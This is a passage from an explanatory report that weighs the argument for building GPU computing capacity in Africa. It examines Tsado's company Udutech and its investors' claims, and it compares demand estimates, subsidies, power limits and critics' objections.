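Tsado compares GPUs to oil refineries. He told TechCabal that Africa made a mistake in the age of oil by not building refineries and should not repeat it with AI, because GPUs "process data to unlock knowledge and automate progress". Nigeria has long exported crude oil and bought back petrol at a higher price. Tsado wants to change a similar trade in computing, in which African companies send their data to foreign clouds and pay in dollars for the results.

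But Nigeria did have four state-owned refineries by the end of the 1980s. For years they ran far below capacity, largely because of poor maintenance, while the country imported fuel. That history supports Tsado's emphasis on training and upkeep more than it supports buying machines.

The comparison with refineries also fails on ownership of the technology. Refineries contain imported equipment too, but they can last for decades. GPUs go out of date within a few years, so their owners must keep going back to the supplier, and Nvidia had about 94% of the market in early 2025, according to Manouan and colleagues. A country that installs imported GPUs gains control over where it processes its data, but it still depends on Nvidia for the next generation and on the United States for permission to export it.

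Udutech has partnered with Chipmango, a US-based start-up that trains Nigerian engineers to design chips. The partners hope Udutech can buy locally designed AI chips within three to five years. TechCabal's *The chips in your phone may have been designed in Nigeria* (2025) describes a Lagos office where engineers design and check chips for clients, including one for a heart monitor. Chipmango reported about $200,000 in yearly revenue. It has since raised $1.9 million, according to Condia's *ChipMango raises $1.9 million seed round to expand chip-design operations*.

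Google has spent more than $5 billion on alternatives to Nvidia's chips, over 2,600 times as much as Chipmango raised. A Nigerian rival to the H100 by 2030 is therefore very unlikely. A modest chip that runs trained models and tolerates power cuts is more plausible. Chipmango does not manufacture chips, so a factory abroad would have to make even this one.

Tsado also wants African companies to own what comes out of the refineries. Udutech aims to nurture at least ten Nigerian "AI Primes", locally built companies that could each serve more than a million users. If they succeed, they will also be good customers for Udutech. GPUs in Africa may help these companies, but a company can reach that scale without them. WeFarm, one of Tsado's examples from 2021, reached two million farmers by text message.

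### An investor's claims and a seller's interest

Launch Africa, a venture capital firm, has invested in Udutech. It explains why in *Expanding access to AI compute for the Next Billion*, where it claims that the company is "already cash-flow positive", meaning that more money comes in than goes out. Launch Africa benefits if others think well of Udutech, and it publishes no accounts to support the claim.

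Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that $1 GPUs cover their costs. Launch Africa also says that Udutech has deployed GPUs for the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and several national governments. Payments for those projects could keep the company's cash flow positive while the rental business loses money. Any donated machines would also make the figures look better, because Udutech would not have paid for them.

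Launch Africa's other claims need similar care. It calls Udutech Africa's only live GPU cloud "with real institutional traction", a phrase vague enough to exclude most rivals. WeeTracker's *Deal Street* reports that Launch Africa has also invested in one of those rivals, Yamify, which offers GPU-powered AI tools from African data centres. Launch Africa expects Africa's AI compute market to reach $2.4 billion a year by 2028, while a forecast in TechCabal puts Nigeria's GPU rental market at only $35 million in 2030. The forecasts cover different markets, but Nigeria is one of Africa's largest economies, so a 70-fold gap suggests that at least one of them is far off.

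Tsado now sells the kind of hardware he recommends. CNN introduced him as the head of a non-profit when it quoted him on Cassava in April 2025, although by Onyango's account he had launched Udutech two months earlier. In 2024, he and Lee had asked the AI Hub for Sustainable Development to help finance local GPUs, and the Hub later chose Udutech for its AI Infrastructure Builder Programme. Launch Africa says he works with African governments on their AI strategies, while his company supplies GPUs to governments. An adviser in that position has a reason to recommend hardware over cloud credits or training.

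None of this makes the argument wrong. Tsado published the case for local GPUs before Udutech's launch, though only three months before, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Starting a company also suggests that he believes it. His interest matters more where readers have to take his word, as when he told TechCabal that demand was already overwhelming while he was raising money to meet it. Udutech's records of how many hours customers rent its GPUs, and how much of the cost donors have covered, could settle whether demand is that high.

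## Demand, use and criticism, December 2025 to December 2026

Many African data centres have space they cannot fill, which complicates Tsado's case for more hardware. He wrote about this for the World Economic Forum in December 2025 with Robin Miller, co-founder of Axum, an advisory firm that works on Africa. *Africa's AI moment* calls the combination of scarce GPUs and empty data centres a "compute paradox".

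### Empty racks and expensive GPUs

A rack is the metal frame that holds servers. An unused rack is usually floor space with electricity and cooling where a customer can install machines, so a city can have plenty of empty racks and hardly any GPUs. Tsado and Miller concluded that Africa needs new data centres less than it needs cheaper GPUs, cheaper power and organised demand. In 2024 Tsado and Lee had hoped that a successful cluster would attract private investors, but Tsado now also wanted someone to secure customers.

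Africa Business' *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* also supports the claim about racks. It summarises an industry association's report that new sites take a long time to fill and that companies are moving to the cloud only gradually. The slow move to the cloud has little to do with AI, since a firm that keeps its accounts on a computer in its own office needs no rack space for them, whatever GPUs cost.

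Tsado and Miller blame several market failures that reinforce one another. Lenders charge African infrastructure projects more than their low default rates justify. Investors don't know how much compute people would buy, and developers don't know what is for sale. Power, internet connections and regulation have to be in place at the same time, but no single company controls all three. Shrinking training budgets leave too few people who can use the machines.

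The result is low utilization, which forces owners to charge more per hour, and the higher prices drive more customers away. Tsado and Miller also concede that even in rich countries, it remains unclear which jobs justify the cost of a GPU and who should pay.

### Subsidies, guarantees and a coalition

They propose that philanthropies and "impact" investors, who want social benefits as well as profit, take the early risks. One method is first-loss capital. If a donor puts $3 million into a $10 million project and the project loses $2 million, the donor bears the whole loss instead of sharing it with the commercial investors. Donors could also guarantee loans, or protect owners from a fall in the naira if they earn naira but owe dollars. Governments would become "anchor tenants", large customers whose contracts make a site worth building.

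Tsado and Miller also want donors to subsidise GPU-as-a-service until utilisation is high enough to support it. They name Udutech as a pioneer of that business. Udutech is Tsado's own company and could receive the subsidy, but a reader would not learn this because the byline identifies him only as co-founder of Alliance4ai.

They expect the market to take five to seven years to develop. Many of the first GPUs would be obsolete by then, so donors would probably have to help replace them before the subsidies ended.

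The Africa Green Compute Coalition is meant to organise all this by bringing together governments, funders, energy companies and technical experts. It belongs to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development and was part of the Hub's launch in June 2025. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) lists Alliance4ai, Axum, the Italian computing consortium Cineca and the Kenyan company Kytabu as partners in its main report.

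### Did a GPU server make InstaDeep?

The best-known success story Tsado and Miller cite is InstaDeep, the Tunisian company that Tsado had praised in 2021 for starting with two laptops. They write that in 2018 it invested in an Nvidia DGX, a GPU server, "catalyzing its growth to a $680 million valuation".

InstaDeep was already growing by then. It had 60 employees in 2018, according to Al-Monitor (2024), and Today Africa says it had moved its headquarters to London in 2016 because Tunisian regulations made it hard to raise large sums. It could afford a server that most start-ups could not, so the purchase may have been as much a result of its growth as a cause of it.

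InstaDeep started working with its later buyer, the German vaccine maker BioNTech, in 2019. Pharmaphorum's *BioNTech buys UK-based AI startup InstaDeep in £562m deal* describes a 2020 alliance built around a joint laboratory in London and Mainz. InstaDeep raised $100 million in January 2022, partly from BioNTech (BioCentury, 2023). In Connecting Africa's *Hot startup of the month*, co-founder Karim Beguir attributes the company's growth to its focus on clients' specific needs.

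The $680 million valuation of InstaDeep includes up to £200 million that depended on the company's later performance. BioNTech (2023) agreed to pay about £362 million ($440 million) upfront for the shares it did not already own.

The server probably did help, because a company that constantly trains models benefits a lot from having its own machine. But that is a reason to own GPUs, wherever they are. InstaDeep (2021) announced in April that its supercomputer was in a data centre in Harlow, England.

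Tsado and Miller's second Tunisian example is closer to what they propose. They say the country's leading incubator shared a similar system among eight start-ups, which then attracted new capital. This may be the eight-A100 server that InstaDeep (2021) offered to Tunisian developers that November, at a public innovation centre in Tunis. The server cost more than 500,000 dinars, then about $175,000, close to the $160,000 implied by Tsado and Lee's calculation. InstaDeep stationed engineers at the centre to train users and help them run their projects. If this was the system, the start-ups received expert help as well as hardware, and investors may have valued either. Users reached the server through "a managed connection service", so it may not have been in Tunisia.

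### How much is 7 million GPU-hours?

Tsado and Miller want to organise the demand for compute from researchers, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. They say these groups have an unmet demand for 7 million GPU-hours to train models over three years. They also repeat the claim that only five percent of AI innovators have reliable access to advanced compute.

Three years contain 26,280 hours, so 266 GPUs running nonstop could meet the whole demand of seven million GPU-hours. At 50% utilization, it would take 532. A site with 2,000 GPUs running nonstop could supply the same hours in 146 days. A single project announced in August 2026 would come close to meeting the three-year demand even at 50% utilization. Moyo (2026), in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, reports that three companies are installing more than 50 servers in South Africa with Nvidia's B300,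 a far more powerful chip than the A100. Tsado and Miller do not say which GPU their hours refer to.

Their estimate leaves out inference, the work of running a model after training, which continues for as long as people use the service. A service that keeps ten GPUs busy day and night uses about 263,000 GPU-hours in three years, so 27 such services would need as much as the entire estimate. Inference can also benefit more than training from nearby machines. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements in which a signal from Africa took 74 to 84 milliseconds to reach a big cloud company's servers and return, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. That delay makes no difference to an overnight training job, but it can lengthen the pauses in a spoken conversation.

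The estimate also excludes governments, banks and other large companies. It doesn't specify a price, although people want many more GPU-hours at $1 each than at $10.

Axum may be the source of the 7 million. Its *Insights* page lists an *Africa Green Compute Report* dated 4 November 2025, a month before the article. Consultancy.africa says an Axum report estimated that Africa needs $2.5 billion of investment by 2030. But when UNDP announced the coalition's report in June 2025, with Axum as a partner, it put the investment gap at $30 billion. Neither Consultancy.africa nor UNDP explains how these sums were calculated.

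The three figures can't describe the same gap. The larger estimate of Cassava's project works out to about $60,000 per GPU, and at that rate:

- the 266 GPUs needed for 7 million hours would cost $16 million
- $2.5 billion would pay for about 42,000 GPUs
- $30 billion would pay for 500,000 GPUs

The larger sums must therefore cover much more than training by small organisations, such as inference, large customers or new power supplies. Meeting only the demand that Tsado and Miller describe would cost a donor roughly the $15 million that Tsado and Lee requested in 2024.

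### Who used GPUs in 2026

By November 2026, Cassava's "AI factories" had reached capacity sooner than expected, an executive in the group told the South African technology site Gadget. Bannier (2026) reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that the Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs. The group was considering a second South African site in Johannesburg and hoped to have 40,000 GPUs across the continent by 2030, if customers wanted them.

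This supports Tsado's view that GPUs will attract users. It also fits the paradox, since customers seem to want the chips more than the floor space. But the claim comes from a seller, who did not identify the customers. "Capacity" may also mean that customers have reserved all the GPUs, not that they are using them all.

If the Cape Town GPUs really are fully in use, they supply up to 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, two and a half times what Tsado and Miller estimated for three years. So most of the demand is probably for inference or from larger organisations. A start-up with $1,000 a month may be no better off, and could even find it harder to get a machine.

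The AI Hub helped that kind of user directly, though mostly with machines outside Africa. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators. According to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026), the innovators used Leonardo, a supercomputer that Cineca runs in Italy, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. It is unclear how many hours came from each. The Hub chose 120 ventures from more than 300 applications and supported them from November 2025 to April 2026, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 120 African startups keys to AI revolution*.

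In 2024 Tsado and Lee had described two options, commercial credits or GPUs in Africa. Time on a European public supercomputer is a third, and it was available quickly. The 130 innovators received an average of 11,500 GPU-hours each, worth about $18,000 at the November 2026 median price for chips of the A100 and H100 generations. One of them, Crane AI Labs, used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. But the support ended after six months, and Tsado and Lee had warned that credits were temporary in the same way. It also does not suit anyone who has to keep data in their own country.

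The programme also suggests that the figure of 7 million GPU-hours is too low. Using 1.5 million hours in six months takes 345 GPUs running nonstop, more than the 266 that would supposedly meet the whole continent's unmet training demand. Some recipients may not have used their full allowance, and free hours attract users who would not pay, but 130 ventures are a small fraction of Africa's AI developers.

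The shared cluster planned at the University of Cape Town is the closest match to Tsado's 2024 proposal. In March 2026 the university aimed to have it running within 12 months, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 by the end of the third. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare jobs offline, send them when they have a connection and collect the results later. Planned solar panels should produce 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year. That averages about 26 kilowatts, enough for two servers with eight H100s each.

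The cluster was still being designed when the university held its workshop in May. According to Thwani, participants stressed that users would need storage, training and technical support as well as hardware. That agrees with Tsado and Miller's diagnosis, but the cluster itself can't provide evidence before 2027.

### AI BRIDGE: 30 days or 18 hours

The most specific evidence about Tsado's platform, the Africa GPU Hub, comes from AI BRIDGE, a project to reduce gender bias in African-language data. AfriLabs, a network of African innovation centres, runs the project. AfricaNewsAnalysis reported on 4 December 2026 that the team had trained its model on GPUs in Nigeria through the hub. The team said the price was about 30% lower than the alternatives it had considered, and that the GPU time for the training job fell from 30 days to 18 hours.

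That makes the job 40 times faster, but the article does not say what hardware would have taken 30 days. If it was a laptop or an old graphics card, any modern GPU server might have produced a similar gain. If it was one GPU of the kind the Hub used, the Hub would have had to divide the work perfectly among 40 of them. The 30 days may also have been an estimate, since few teams would run a job for a month just to make the comparison.

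The 30% saving is more believable, but its importance depends on the size of the bill. If the team used eight GPUs at $1 an hour each, 18 hours cost $144, and the alternative would have cost about $206. A saving of $62 matters much less than the other two benefits the team reported, avoiding a queue of several weeks and keeping the data in Nigeria. The article mentions Google and Microsoft as the usual foreign options, but smaller rental companies often charge less.

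### Critics of the hardware push

Little or no published criticism seems to address Tsado by name. Critics have instead challenged the wider enthusiasm for AI hardware in Africa, and some of their objections apply to him more than others do.

Kgothatso Meka, founder of the investment firm Tiego Capital, argues in *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era* that the problem is far larger than advocates admit. He had watched speakers at a G20 event celebrate a rise from 80 GPUs to 2,000, which he wrote could support "only a handful of meaningful AI projects". India, with a population similar to Africa's, had reached 38,000 in its national programme, and Meta deployed about 350,000 H100 GPUs in 2024.

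That is true for anyone who wants to compete with Meta. But at the rate the AI Hub handed out hours, 2,000 GPUs could support about 750 ventures at a time. Tsado's answer, that he is building for access and not for superintelligence, is convincing here but less so for inference, because a few popular services could use all 2,000 GPUs.

Meka also points out that many African health, school, court and property records are still on paper, which AI can't use. Tsado and Miller accept that developers need better data, and Tsado has argued that GPUs give people a reason to collect it. A hospital with paper files still has to pay someone to type them in. A report covered in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* recommends that governments move national ID and financial systems to local servers to create steady demand. Much of that work needs ordinary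 servers, so it would increase demand for data centre space sooner than demand for GPUs. Meka suggests renting foreign compute under strict local rules while the other problems are being fixed.

Electricity is a more serious obstacle for large projects. Tsado and Miller cited a plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 for a $1 billion geothermal data centre in Kenya as a sign of growing capacity, although they noted that its timetable was uncertain. In May 2026 Kenya's president said a lack of power made the project unlikely to go ahead, according to *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul* (Akwagyiram, 2026). allAfrica reports that Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, said at the trade show GITEX Kenya that the site would eventually have used more than half the country's power. By his own figures the share was a third, or one gigawatt of the 3,000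 megawatts that Kenya produces, which would still be hard for any grid to spare.

Tsado's proposals need far less power. Boyd Chislett, chief executive of Africa Data Centres, said at a conference panel that Bannier covered that 40,000 GPUs would require over 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 266 GPUs that would meet Tsado and Miller's estimate would need about two-thirds of a megawatt. Achireko writes in *Are Africa's power grids ready for the AI data centre boom?* that data centres have not yet overwhelmed African grids, though McKinsey expects their demand to grow from 0.4 to 2.2 gigawatts by 2030.

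Cassava's chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, has said that "the cost of AI is going to be the cost of energy". This is an exaggeration for expensive chips. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 2.5 kilowatts costs 38 cents an hour, which is under 3% of the $13.55 an hour that allAfrica reported for an H100 in Africa. Electricity would have to cost about $2.50 per kilowatt-hour to explain the whole $6.23 difference from the global price. Scarce supply probably explains much more of that difference, which supports Tsado's argument. Electricity matters more on the Africa GPU Hub, where 38 cents would be more than a third of the advertised $1 an hour.

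Electricity supply still limits what GPUs can do for the wider economy. Tsado and Miller say that solving the compute paradox could unlock $1.2 to $1.5 trillion by 2030. Akwagyiram reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger than expected over the next decade, or roughly $80 billion a year at its present size. Even that gain depends on better electricity, internet access and skills. Tsado and Miller propose developing renewable power and compute together. Manouan and colleagues similarly suggest that a data centre could be the large, reliable customer that persuades investors to build a power plant.

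But someone has to bear the losses if data centres attract too few customers. Okoth also said at GITEX Kenya that the main obstacle to the geothermal project was G42's request for government guarantees, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. Tsado and Miller also want guarantees, but from philanthropies and impact investors. Their plan for governments to be anchor tenants would still commit public money. Kyle Hiebert warns in the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* that projects are more likely to be delayed or cancelled because foreign investment in Africa fell 42% in the first half of 2025. Akwagyiram cites Hiebert's further objection that data centres create few local jobs and could divert money from more urgent needs.

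Hiebert also doubts that putting machines in Africa gives Africans control of them. *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 publicly announced projects worth $12.7 billion between 2019 and 2025. Capital and physical infrastructure took 73% of the funding, while a few global technology companies kept control of the compute. A country can therefore host the building and supply the electricity while a foreign company decides who gets the GPUs and at what price.

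Tsado's plan to sell small systems to African banks, telecom operators and philanthropies partly answers this objection, because the buyers would own the machines and set the terms. They would still depend on Nvidia for new chips, and they would have to keep other people's data safe on shared machines. The Nigerian cybersecurity analyst Blessing Ezeobioha argues that this requires clear accountability and proof that the protections work, even when the servers are in Nigeria.
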